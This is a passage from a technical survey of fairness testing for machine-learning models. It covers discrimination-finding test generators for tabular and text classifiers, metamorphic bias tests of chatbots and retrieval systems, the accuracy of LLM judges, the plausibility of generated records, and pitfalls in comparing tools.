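Souani and colleagues tested 18 models on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. Sixteen were smaller models trained further on the legal texts, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Of the texts with two changes, 14.61% produced a different label, and 16.62% of those violations (about 2.4% of these tests) were hidden.

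With HINTER, a tester has to test single changes as well as combined ones. Of the 70,630 single changes that caused a violation, 11,705 had no matching violation in the combined tests. For tabular data, the discrimination check tries every combination of protected values, so it already includes the single changes.

The examples also raise doubts about what the tool measures. In the film review, the two altered words describe different people, so the new text contains no Pakistani trans woman. In a review of *The Aristocats*, the program changed "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly". "Cute" describes the film and carries part of the reviewer's opinion, so a sentiment classifier might reasonably respond to its replacement. The grammar check accepts the replacement because "cute" and "manly" are both adjectives.

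The violation rate also depends heavily on the task. For GPT-3.5, it was 7% on film reviews, where the model chose between two labels, and 91% on EU legislation, where it chose several labels from a list of 100. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the legislation even when the texts were unaltered, with an F1 score of about 0.3. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that were chosen. The model's answers on this task may have been so unstable that almost any edit would change them.

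### Judging open-ended answers

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question without being unfair, so comparing the wording no longer works as a test oracle. In *Meta-Fair*, Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) applied the exact comparison from METAL, an earlier framework, to their own data. The comparison flagged every pair as biased because no two answers were identical.

BiasAsker, which Wan and colleagues presented in 2023, avoids this difficulty by asking questions whose answers are easy to classify. It combines social groups with prejudiced claims to form questions such as "Are old people worse at learning than young people?", and checks whether the chatbot agrees. It also asks about the same claim for different groups and compares the answers. The method detects a chatbot that endorses a prejudice when asked directly, but not one that gives women and men different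 career advice.

Later work compares answers to ordinary requests. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses relations based on tone and sentiment, including for combinations of demographic attributes. Meta-Fair uses language models to write the tests and to judge the answers:

1. A generator model writes two prompts, such as one about the key skills of an engineer and one about those of a Catholic engineer.
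2. The model under test answers both with a list of up to 100 words. Its instructions tell it not to mention the demographic attribute.
3. A judge model reads both prompts and both answers, and decides whether the attribute influenced them. It can also call a test invalid or impossible to decide.

There are 14 relations, and some replace the judge with a fixed rule. The table shows six of them.

| Relation | Example | Counts as biased if | Share flagged |
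|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribute | Skills of an engineer or a Catholic engineer | The judge decides so | 42% |
| Names | Business advice for Khadija or Teresa | The judge decides so | 14% |
| Sentence completion | Aspirations of a child or a child from a poor family | The judge decides so | 85% |
| Score | Reliability of a homeless person or a landlord, from 1 to 5 | The scores differ by at least 3 | 3% |
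| Yes or no | Whether a person with red or black hair is more likely to succeed in business | The answers differ | 20% |
| Ranking | Leadership styles for a gay or a lesbian leader | The rank correlation is below 0.3 | 32% |

The main experiment ran 3,350 tests on each of 11 models and flagged 29% of the 36,850 results as biased. The rate ranged from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates do not apply to current chatbots.

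They also depend on how strict each relation is. A sentence about a poor child's hopes could reasonably mention money, yet the judge is instructed to treat any change in content as possible bias. The score rule is more lenient, since a chatbot that rated landlords 5 and homeless people 3 would pass.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

Romero-Arjona and colleagues measured the judges' errors by having two people label 470 test pairs, of which 35% were biased. The next table covers the seven relations in which the judge receives both prompts. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the human reviewers also considered biased, and recall is the share of biased pairs that the judge flagged.

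| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Llama 3.3, the judge in the main experiment, missed a third of the biased pairs, and one in four of the pairs it flagged were not biased. Using a different judge could therefore change a chatbot's measured bias rate considerably, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. The judge also needs to see both prompts. When Llama 3.3 saw only the second prompt and the chatbot's answer to it, its precision rose to 0.93 but its recall fell to 0.20.

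Romero-Arjona and colleagues report an average precision of 92% for their main experiment, but this figure appears to exclude invalid tests. Of the 670 flagged pairs that people reviewed, 86 were invalid, in some cases because the model had treated a name such as Krishna or Moses as a reference to the religious figure. Both reviewers independently agreed with the judge on 533 of the 670 pairs (80%), which is a better guide to how many flagged pairs a tester could use.

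Randomness also makes the verdicts less certain. Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 134 tests ten times on each model and measured the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenting verdict in ten gives 0.47. Average entropy was 0.52 for the single-attribute relation and 0.10 for scores. A simple control is to send the original prompt twice and have the judge compare the answers. Because the prompts are identical, any bias it flags must come from randomness or from the judge.

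*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a fixed format for such test cases. The format specifies the intent of the prompt, the conversational context, the fairness threshold and the test environment, so another tester could repeat the test under the same conditions.

### Chatbots that retrieve documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called the retriever searches a collection for passages related to the prompt and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. A demographic detail can affect the answer by changing which passages the retriever finds or how the model responds to them.

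Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three small models on sentiment classification. They compared each of 100 texts alone with the same text plus each of 21 descriptions of race, gender, sexual orientation or age, which gave 2,100 pairs per model. The label changed in 17.95% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30.19% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.00% for Nemotron 8B.

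The retriever supplied four online comments for each text. The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 28.5% of pairs. Race accounted for about half of the violations, both in the retrieved comments and in the final labels. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the main source of the unfairness.

Their later analysis does not support this well. *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74.3% of the changed labels occurred in pairs where the number of toxic comments had stayed the same. From their counts, the label changed in 24% of cases where that number had changed and in 28% of cases where it had not, so a changed number did not make a violation more likely. Retrieval could still matter, because the retriever can return a different set of four comments with the same number of toxic ones.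 A more direct test would keep the retrieved passages fixed and change only the description, then do the reverse.

The later analysis found no significant difference in the final labels between the four categories for any model. Race had also looked like the main cause because 10 of the 21 descriptions concerned it.

Another weakness of comparing a text with and without a description is that adding almost any sentence might change the label. A tester can instead compare two descriptions, or include a neutral description of similar length as a control.

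For open-ended questions, Oliveira and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and counted a violation if the similarity between two answers was below 0.85. In a trial run, the median similarity was 0.48, so more than half of the pairs would have failed. One of their questions was "What is really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" Smoking and eating too much sugar are both good answers, but they could score below 0.85 and be counted as a violation.

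Such an oracle is a poor measure of how often a chatbot discriminates, but it may still help to compare two versions of a system, because the same false alarms affect both. Oliveira and colleagues used 12,474 pairs to compare ordinary retrieval with a version that reorders passages using the links between them. The violation rates differed by only 0.08 percentage points, so reordering had almost no effect on the measured unfairness.

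### Which method to use

Templates or a grammar are a good first way to test a text classifier because they require no access to the network's internals and let the tester control every word. BiasFinder is more suitable for a classifier that will process long, varied texts about people. ADF is worth the extra work if the tester has the network's gradients and needs many failing examples close to real text.

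For a chatbot, relations with scores or yes-or-no answers are the easiest place to start because they need no judge model and vary less between runs. They don't detect differences in tone and advice, which require open-ended prompts and a judge model. The tester should then have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged pairs, since checking only flagged pairs can't show how much the judge model missed.

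In an intersectional test, a template with one slot for the whole person ensures that both attributes belong to the same individual. To test nationality and gender together, a tester could run "The British man feels angry", then replace "British man" with "British woman", "Pakistani man" and "Pakistani woman". These four sentences cover each single change and the combined one. HINTER is useful for finding candidates in existing documents, but someone should check that both altered words refer to the same person.

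## Checking that generated cases are plausible

A generator that changes fields one at a time can produce a record of a person who could not exist. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network that grants a loan to a ten-year-old. Most generators count such a record as a success if changing the protected attribute changes the decision. But the network's output for such a record may be close to arbitrary, and the fairness violation may never affect a real applicant. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic records can make their tool DICE overstate discrimination.

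Unrealistic test records can understate how much a model discriminates. In the experiments for *Latent Imitator*, 16.3% of the real rows in Census Income were individual discriminatory instances (IDIs) for race, compared with 7.1% of randomly generated records. For age, the figures were 26.9% and 10.7%. The two rates were much closer on German Credit and Bank Marketing.

### Values, combinations and distributions

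A range check tests whether each value falls within the limits for its field. Du and Chen allow only values that occur in the training data, which for age in Census Income means 17 to 90. AITEST, the tool in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021), also infers its limits from data. Because such a check tests each field separately, it rejects a ten-year-old borrower but accepts a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

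Constraints between features can reject implausible combinations of values. A tester can write these constraints by hand. For example, Monjezi and colleagues suggest a rule that nobody below a certain age is married. A program can also derive constraints from data. *TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds values that often occur together. If nearly every "husband" in the data is male, the program can turn that pattern into a rule. In a small dataset, it may also turn coincidences into rules.

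A record can satisfy every rule and still be very unusual. One way to detect this is to measure its distance from the nearest real record. *Latent Imitator* mainly uses a score for a whole set of records, called average tabular naturalness (ATN):

ATN = ½ × (average similarity of single columns + average similarity of pairs of columns)

For a column of categories, the similarity depends on how much the categories' shares differ between the real and generated data. If 67% of real people and 50% of generated people are men, the sex column scores 0.83. The second term compares correlations, or how often each combination of values occurs. A score of 1 means the generated set matches the real data on all these measures.

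A set of test cases can have a good ATN and still contain implausible records, since one ten-year-old borrower among thousands of ordinary people would hardly lower it. A set of IDIs also need not score 1. If a network discriminates mainly against young part-time workers, even a complete list of the real people affected would differ from the whole population.

### How many cases fail

It is hard to find figures on how many IDIs from tools such as ADF or Aequitas describe impossible people. The closest measurement comes from Dahal and colleagues, who flipped the protected attribute in real test records and counted how many of the altered records satisfied rules they had derived from the data. All the records passed when race was flipped in Census Income and COMPAS, and 99.4% passed when sex was flipped in COMPAS, but only 43% passed when age was flipped in German Credit.

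German Credit is small, so some of the rules may be coincidences, and that last figure does not show that 57% of the flipped records were impossible. The pass rate of the unaltered test records would show how strict the rules are, but Dahal and colleagues do not report it. They also report 45% for changing sex in German Credit, but this is probably a copying error, because every figure in that row matches the row for changing sex and age together.

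There is no figure for flipping sex alone in Census Income, which is the most important case. Dahal and colleagues flip an attribute on its own only if it has little mutual information with every other feature. Mutual information measures how much one feature reveals about another. For sex and relationship in Census Income it is 0.27, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a two-valued attribute. Their tool therefore changes related fields along with sex, and 99.8% of the resulting records satisfied the rules. *Latent Imitator* instead treats the protected attributes as largely unrelated to the others because the average correlation in Census Income is only 0.09, but a low average does not rule out a strong link between two attributes.

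Du and Chen report that about 24% of the pairs from their tool CausalFT were "invalid" before repair. They call a pair invalid if it does not meet the standard definition of an IDI, so the figure does not measure whether the people described could exist.

### Clipping, discarding and pairing

Clipping values to their valid range takes almost no computation, but it doesn't prevent impossible combinations of values. It can also change a record's meaning, as when ADF clipped values and turned a missing country entry into a real country.

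Discarding records that break a rule also deals with implausible combinations of values, but it can remove records that describe real people who are rare in the data. A tester who discards records should report how many they discarded and which rule each one broke.

A third remedy is to require every pair to include a real record, as CausalFT is meant to do. If the two records may differ only in the protected attribute, no generator is needed, because running the discrimination check on every real record finds all such pairs.

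A looser version compares each person with the most similar real person in the other group. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing black-box models, warns that this comparison is inaccurate on small datasets. It fills the gaps with synthetic records, which the tester then has to check for plausibility.

### Latent Imitator

*Latent Imitator* tries to generate plausible records from the start. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into records, and the other tries to tell those records from real ones. Each list is a latent vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. The method needs the dataset and the tested model's probabilities, but not its internals:

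1. Train the GAN on the dataset, which took 13 minutes on average.
2. Generate a million records from random latent vectors and run the tested model on them.
3. Keep the vectors whose records received a confident decision, with a score above 0.7, and resample them to get 50,000 for each decision.
4. Fit a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the two groups of vectors. Here z is a latent vector and w is a direction of length 1.
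5. Move each of the million vectors straight to the boundary: z<sub>0</sub> = z − (w·z + b)w.
6. Add a candidate on each side, z<sub>0</sub> + 0.3w and z<sub>0</sub> − 0.3w, because the model's true boundary is probably curved.
7. Turn the three candidates into records and run the discrimination check on each until one proves to be an IDI.

Suppose there are two latent numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (2, 1). Then w·z + b = 1, so z<sub>0</sub> = (1.4, 0.2), and the other candidates are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04). All three should produce records on which the model is nearly undecided, so even a small effect of the protected attribute can change the decision.

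The table shows averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with six-layer networks. The counts come from runs of up to an hour.

| Generator | ATN | IDIs found |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Generation | 48.6% | 8,121 |
| ExpGA | 55.3% | 49,981 |
| Aequitas | 58.3% | 2,451 |
| EIDIG | 69.0% | 8,222 |
| ADF | 69.1% | 7,987 |
| NeuronFair | 69.4% | 8,301 |
| Latent Imitator | 81.3% | 149,711 |

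Latent Imitator's advantage in ATN is partly expected, because the GAN learns to reproduce the distribution that ATN measures. Latent Imitator also scored better on how easily a classifier could tell the generated records from real ones and on how far they lay from their nearest real neighbours. All of these measures are statistical, and none uses human ratings.

These checks also cover only one record in each pair. The GAN generates that record, and the discrimination check creates the other by changing only the protected attribute. A plausible record of a man listed as "husband" can therefore still be paired with a record of a woman listed as "husband".

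The boundary helps more when it fits better. On Census Income, replacing it with a random boundary reduced the average number of IDIs from 56,637 to 8,418. The fit was much worse on German Credit. When personal status was tested on that dataset, the run ended after 40 minutes, probably because it had used all its starting points. About 16% of the starting points had produced an IDI. Since 14% of random records were IDIs, three random records per starting point would have included at least one IDI 37% of the time. The boundary therefore did not help in that case, unless the published count leaves out many duplicates.

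### Measuring changes to text

For text, Zhang and colleagues judged ADF's results by their similarity to the original comments. The main kinds of measure miss different things:

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace | How much each word matters |
| BLEU | How many runs of one to four words also occur in the original | Whether a new word keeps the meaning |
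| Semantic similarity | The directions of two vectors that represent the texts | Differences between words used in similar contexts, such as names of groups |

In ADF's example comment, which has 41 words excluding its heading, one step replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" and another replaced "many" with "several". Each replacement alone gives an edit distance of 1 and a BLEU score of about 0.94, although only the first changes whom the comment is about.

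On Wikipedia Comments, ADF's IDIs differed from the originals by 3.13 words on average. In one comparison, with race as the protected attribute, the average BLEU score was 0.86 and the semantic similarity 0.91. The texts therefore stayed close to the originals, but a tester still has to read a sample to find out whether they make sense. Testers also have to inspect samples of tabular data. For *FairLay-ML* (2024), a tool for debugging fairness, researchers drew 100 Census Income test cases at random and judged by hand how natural they were.

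### Do unrealistic cases count?

*FairLay-ML* also gives a useful example for this dispute. A model predicts a high income for a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship field is "husband". Changing only his sex lowers the prediction to a low income, but also changing "husband" to "wife" returns it to a high income. *FairLay-ML* calls the result of changing sex alone a false positive.

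The pair is a false positive if it is taken as evidence that the model treats real husbands and wives differently, since the model predicts a high income for both. It does show that the model's prediction depends on sex, because sex was the only input that changed. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses sex at all can therefore accept the pair, however unlikely the second record is. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) avoids the contradiction in some of its tests by updating the dependent fields along with the protected attribute, but those tests no longer isolate the effect of that attribute.

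There are also good reasons to keep unlikely records. Du and Chen do not assume any constraints on the protected attribute, because such constraints can themselves be discriminatory. They give the example of a talented student who graduates from university unusually young. A rule linking age to education would remove that student from the test. Rules derived from data are generally most likely to exclude people who are rare in the data, and these may include the minorities that the test is meant to protect. Deployed systems also receive records with mistakes and still make decisions about the people concerned.

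Counting unlikely records is hardest to justify when the result is a rate or a ranking. A network that behaves erratically only on records of impossible people could have more IDIs than one that discriminates against real applicants, and a tester who compared the totals would choose the wrong network. It is therefore best to keep the unlikely cases but count them separately.

### Checking three records

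In this hypothetical example, a generator has produced three Census Income records, and changing the sex field changes the decision for each one. The tester has found that 95% of real test records differ from their nearest training record in at most three fields, and so sets the limit at three fields.

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and education | 18, doctorate | 45, high school | 52, bachelor's degree |
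| Marital status and relationship | Never married, own child | Married, husband | Divorced, not in family |
| Sex and weekly hours | Female, 40 | Male, 45 | Male, 40 |
| Are all values in range? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the combination plausible? | No, too young for a doctorate | Yes | Yes |
| Fields that differ from the nearest training record | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Is the partner plausible? | No, for the same reason | No, a female "husband" | Yes |

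Record A describes an 18-year-old with a doctorate, which is so unlikely that the record should not count towards an estimate of how many applicants the network treats differently. The tester keeps it on a separate list instead of discarding it, because such an applicant could exist.

Record B would pass any check of the generated record alone. The tester runs the network again with "husband" changed to "wife". If the decision returns to the original, as in the *FairLay-ML* example, the pair shows that the network uses the sex field, but not that it would treat a real wife differently. If the decision stays changed, there is stronger evidence that the network would treat a real wife differently, although the relationship field could also be responsible for the change.

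Record C and its partner pass every check. The tester reports one plausible IDI, one with a contradictory partner, and one that describes an unlikely person, instead of a total of three.

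## Comparing test generators fairly

A paper that introduces a test generator usually reports that it finds several times as many IDIs as older tools. Even when accurate, this figure can be a poor guide to which tool is better, because it depends on how many inputs each tool generated as well as what share of them were IDIs. Zhang and colleagues published both numbers for ADF and Aequitas, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

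### Sixteen times as many IDIs, or twice as many

On Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF found 47,644 IDIs, 16 times as many as the 2,930 found by Aequitas. But ADF also generated about eight times as many distinct inputs (259,227 versus 32,148), and each was about twice as likely to be an IDI (18.4% versus 9.1%).

| Dataset and protected attribute | IDIs, Aequitas | IDIs, ADF | Ratio | Success rate, Aequitas | Success rate, ADF |
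|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 2,930 | 47,644 | 16.3 | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| Census Income, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 29.4 | 8.7% | 40.4% |
| Census Income, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 42.5 | 10.6% | 52.3% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 40.8 | 27.2% | 52.1% |
| German Credit, personal status | 4,996 | 73,497 | 14.7 | 15.1% | 23.5% |
| German Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 6.1 | 38.6% | 58.7% |

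The paper's headline figure of 25 times is the average of the six ratios. Dividing ADF's total by Aequitas's total gives 17 times. The average success rates, 40.9% and 18.2%, differ by a factor of only 2.2.

ADF generated more inputs than Aequitas mostly because each IDI found in the global phase led to another 1,000 attempts in the local phase. For sex, ADF started the local phase with 334 IDIs and Aequitas with 37, so ADF made about 334,000 local attempts and Aequitas about 37,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute Aequitas's smaller search partly to duplicates. That fits the results for age, where roughly 56% of Aequitas's attempts and 75% of ADF's gave distinct inputs. For sex, however, Aequitas had the higher share, about 85% compared with ADF's 77%.

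Aequitas could have closed the gap in starting points with little extra sampling. At its 3.7% success rate in the global phase, collecting 334 starting points would take about 9,000 random records, far fewer than the 334,000 local attempts.

The timings also support the smaller figure. With sex as the protected attribute, ADF took 79 seconds to generate 1,000 IDIs and Aequitas took 158, so ADF found about twice as many in the same time on this network. At those speeds, ADF would have needed about an hour for its 47,644 IDIs, and Aequitas less than eight minutes for its 2,930. Yet the paper's abstract presents the 25-fold average as a gain within the same time.

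### When the gain is speed

Symbolic Generation does not have the same two phases as ADF, so Zhang and colleagues compared them by running each for 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many IDIs on average, but the average success rates were almost the same, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for Symbolic Generation. ADF found more because it generated inputs faster. With sex as the protected attribute in Census Income, ADF generated 22,977 distinct inputs and Symbolic Generation generated 1,482.

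Symbolic Generation had a slightly higher success rate than ADF in five of the six cases, although Zhang and colleagues say that ADF won on this measure too. ADF has the higher average only because of the age case in German Credit, where its rate was 68.0% and Symbolic Generation's was 57.2%.

ADF's greater speed is useful, since a tester with 500 seconds would get 4,164 IDIs for sex instead of 280. But speed depends on the code and the hardware, and Zhang and colleagues timed their own reconstruction of Symbolic Generation. ADF's speed also varied within the paper, since 4,164 IDIs in 500 seconds is 120 seconds per 1,000, compared with 79 seconds in the separate timing.

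A test generator's speed matters less when each discrimination check needs hundreds of runs, because the generator with the higher success rate will usually finish first.

### How large a count can get

The total number of individual discriminatory instances (IDIs) found depends heavily on when the tester stops. With age as the protected attribute in Census Income, ADF found 3,453 IDIs in the 500-second test, 5,055 in the I&D experiments and 256,980 in the comparison with Aequitas. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, the paper on I&D, states the usual aim as "the more IDIs the better", and Du and Chen (2025) still define the goal as finding as many distinct IDIs as possible.

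The last two experiments set very different limits on the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 1,001,000. The I&D paper gives its maximum as 100,100, but it describes 100 global inputs and 100 × 100 local ones, which add up to only 10,100. The difference in limits is enough to make the two counts incomparable, and the networks may have differed too.

A large count of IDIs also includes many near copies. ADF's 47,644 IDIs for the sex attribute came from about 334 starting points, so they may reveal only a few hundred distinct problems.

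Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but papers treat them differently when calculating success rates. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of IDIs by the number of distinct inputs, while Du and Chen (2024) divide by the total number of inputs generated. Using the total would lower ADF's success rate with sex as the protected attribute from 18.4% to about 14%.

BoxQTE, a tool that finds the violating regions before generating IDIs, shows most clearly that an IDI count can be almost any size. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) presented it in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* for models that combine many decision trees. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same score. BoxQTE uses a constraint solver to find pairs of boxes with opposite decisions where changing only the protected attribute can move a record from one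 box to the other.

Suppose one box contains men aged 30 to 50 who work 35 to 60 hours, and the model predicts a high income for all of them. Another contains women aged 25 to 45 who work 20 to 50 hours, and the model predicts a low income for all of them. The boxes overlap at ages 30 to 45 and 35 to 50 hours. Every man in that overlap has a female counterpart who gets the opposite prediction, so all 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of age and hours are discriminatory. BoxQTE adds up such regions, without counting any record twice, to get the exact share of possible records that are IDIs. It can then draw as many IDIs from them as the tester wants.

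Zhao and colleagues trained models of 50 small trees and drew a million records from the regions for each protected attribute. They compared the result with the output of four black-box generators that were each given an hour: AFT, ExpGA, Themis and Symbolic Generation.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Share of possible records that are IDIs | IDIs from BoxQTE | Time for BoxQTE | Most IDIs from another tool in an hour |
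|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 106 s | 155,892 (AFT) |
| German Credit, personal status | 2.19% | 999,997 | 36 s | 142,362 (AFT) |
| Census Income, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 30 s | 94,328 (AFT) |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 32 s | 1,930 (ExpGA) |
| Census Income, sex | 0% | 0 | Under 0.1 s | 0 |

BoxQTE produced about a million IDIs for age in both Bank Marketing and German Credit because Zhao and colleagues chose to draw that many. IDIs were about 200 times as common in the Bank Marketing model as in the German Credit model.

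The speed comparison in this experiment is uneven because BoxQTE reads the trees, which the black-box tools cannot do, and ran up to 17 tasks in parallel. BoxQTE also does not work on neural networks, and the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

Its exact answers can still be used to judge other generators. On a dataset about law students, AFT found no IDIs in an hour, although 0.09% of possible records were IDIs and ExpGA found 18,481. AFT had by far the highest average of the four black-box tools, but a tester who relied on it alone would have passed that model.

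### Estimating how common IDIs are

To estimate how common IDIs are, a tester needs to sample uniformly at random from the whole input space, as Themis does. If 3.14% of 10,000 such records are IDIs, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.34 percentage points.

A generator's success rate cannot replace this estimate, because the generator searches where IDIs are likely. Zhang and colleagues took a random sample for each of their networks, and the IDI rates in these samples rank the networks very differently from the IDI counts. ADF found its highest count, 364,758 IDIs, for age in Bank Marketing, where only 4.6% of random records were IDIs. It found fewer for age in German Credit, 233,664, even though 27.9% of random records there were IDIs.

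The same samples also supply a baseline that the comparison lacks. Zhang and colleagues left out Themis because an earlier study had found it much less effective. But random sampling with as many checks as ADF made would have found a considerable number of IDIs:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Random records that are IDIs | Approximate checks by ADF | IDIs that random sampling would find (estimate) | IDIs that ADF found |
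|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 3.14% | 335,000 | 10,500 | 47,644 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.60% | 873,000 | 40,200 | 364,758 |
| German Credit, age | 27.93% | 594,600 | 166,100 | 233,664 |

These estimates assume few duplicates among the random records. They suggest that ADF's search was about nine times as productive as random sampling on Bank Marketing and 4.5 times as productive for sex in Census Income, but only 1.4 times as productive for age in German Credit. The random IDIs would also be spread across the whole input space, so for German Credit they might well be more useful.

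Because a uniform sample includes many unlikely people, the tester should also report the rate among real records.

### The network under test

ADF's German Credit network was 100% accurate, probably because it had memorised its training records. Zhang and colleagues give one accuracy figure per network and do not say whether they measured it on records held out of training. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari trained a German Credit network that was 68.5% accurate, slightly worse than the 70% accuracy of labelling every borrower in the full dataset a good risk.

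A network that has memorised 600 records has learned little about borrowers whose records fall between those. Its decisions about them may be close to arbitrary, so changing the age could change the decision for no consistent reason. Some of the 27.9% of random records that failed for age may have failed more because of this overfitting than because of a learned bias towards one age group. A tester could check this by training a second network, stopping the training earlier, confirming that the network does better on unseen records, and repeating the random sample.

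The share of possible records that are individual discriminatory instances (IDIs) depends heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues also used 600 German Credit records with 20 attributes, but only 0.04% of possible records were IDIs for age in their model. For sex in Census Income, the share was 3.1% for the neural network and zero for the trees, perhaps because none of the 50 small trees used the sex column. In Bank Marketing, the network had the lower share, at 4.6% against 8.2% for the trees. Differences in encoding may explain part of these gaps.

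Du and Chen's 2024 study asked whether generators also perform differently when the network is less well prepared. Of the 53 fairness testing papers they reviewed, 41 had evaluated their tools under a single assumption about each of three conditions:

- **Hyperparameters** are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Papers usually assume that someone has tuned them for accuracy.
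- **Selection bias** arises when the way people enter the dataset creates a misleading link between a protected attribute and the outcome.
- **Label bias** means that the labels themselves are unfair to some groups, for example because they record past discrimination.

Researchers compared Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reference network with tuned hyperparameters on data from which they had removed both kinds of bias. They then varied one condition at a time, with ten settings for each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. With the different measures of test quality, this gave 10,800 cases.

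The success rate was better than the reference in 22 of the 36 combinations of dataset and generator under selection bias and 23 under label bias, but in only 15 with poorly tuned hyperparameters. Du and Chen argue that biased data made the search easier by giving the generators clearer guidance, while poor tuning weakened that guidance. Alternatively, networks trained on biased data may simply contain more IDIs. A uniform sample from each network would help to separate the two explanations.

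Du and Chen also tested, for each condition, whether the ten settings produced different success rates. The differences were statistically significant in every combination they examined.

A change in conditions can also reverse a ranking. On German Credit, EIDIG had the best average rank for success rate on the reference network but the worst under label bias. On Census Income, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, however, EIDIG was best or tied for best under every condition. A ranking from one network may therefore hold on others, but a tester cannot know that without trying them.

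Du and Chen also checked neuron coverage, a shortcut that some testers use in place of IDIs. It measures how much of a network the test inputs activate, much as code coverage measures how many lines of a program a test runs. When hyperparameters varied, most coverage measures correlated only weakly with the success rate. When the bias in the data varied, many correlations were stronger, but their direction depended on the measure. Plain neuron coverage was generally helpful, while two measures based on extreme activation values tended to be misleading. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a generator has found most of the discrimination.

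### Training the same network twice

Training a network twice with identical settings can produce two different networks. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same data, design, software, hardware and random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The results still differed because parallel computation can add numbers in a different order, which changes how they are rounded. These tiny differences can grow during training.

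In the most extreme case, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points across the 16 runs. Another model scored 17.9% on a measure of group disparity in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of a 20% threshold used in a US court case. Other models hardly varied on some measures.

This variation can reverse a comparison. In one pair of runs, a method for reducing bias scored 6.1% and an ordinary model scored 7.8%, where a lower score means less bias. Averaged over 16 runs, the method scored 8.7% and the ordinary model 7.4%, so the method had increased bias. Qian and colleagues found that comparing single runs could mislead in this way in 14 of 154 comparisons.

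Qian and colleagues measured group fairness on images, so their figures do not show how much IDI counts vary on small tabular networks. The same problem applies there, though. Running a generator 30 times on one network measures the generator's randomness but not the randomness of training. A comparison needs to measure both, and training with different seeds will probably add more variation than Qian and colleagues measured. Only 11 of the 32 fairness papers they surveyed had used several identical training runs.

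### Getting the tools to run

Repeating a comparison requires installing the tools first. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 published fairness testing tools, allowing two hours for each because they thought a professional tester would spend about that long on a first look. They could install and use only five: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER. The others failed because of outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links or missing instructions.

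The 41 tools included Themis, Aequitas, ExpGA, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE, none of which passed. The five tools that passed mostly do other jobs. For example, LTDD looks for biased features in training data, and Fairea compares methods for repairing models. Only scikit-fairness still received regular updates.

Two hours is a strict limit, and research teams have since run several of the failed generators. The result is therefore evidence that the tools are hard to use, but their code may still be repairable. This difficulty affects published comparisons, because a team that cannot run an old tool has to rebuild it or leave it out. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that only four of the 32 papers they surveyed had a working package for reproducing the results.

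Newer tools are easier to start but are used to answer different questions. FairLint-DL, the Visual Studio Code extension by Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, runs when a developer right-clicks a data file. It suggests protected attributes from the column names, trains a network and produces a report. The first training takes about 77 seconds, and an analysis with a saved network takes about 12 seconds.

However, FairLint-DL tests its own network, and the developer's model may behave differently. FairLint-DL's headline percentage also does not count IDIs. The tool is therefore best suited to a quick first look at a dataset, before the developer has trained a model.

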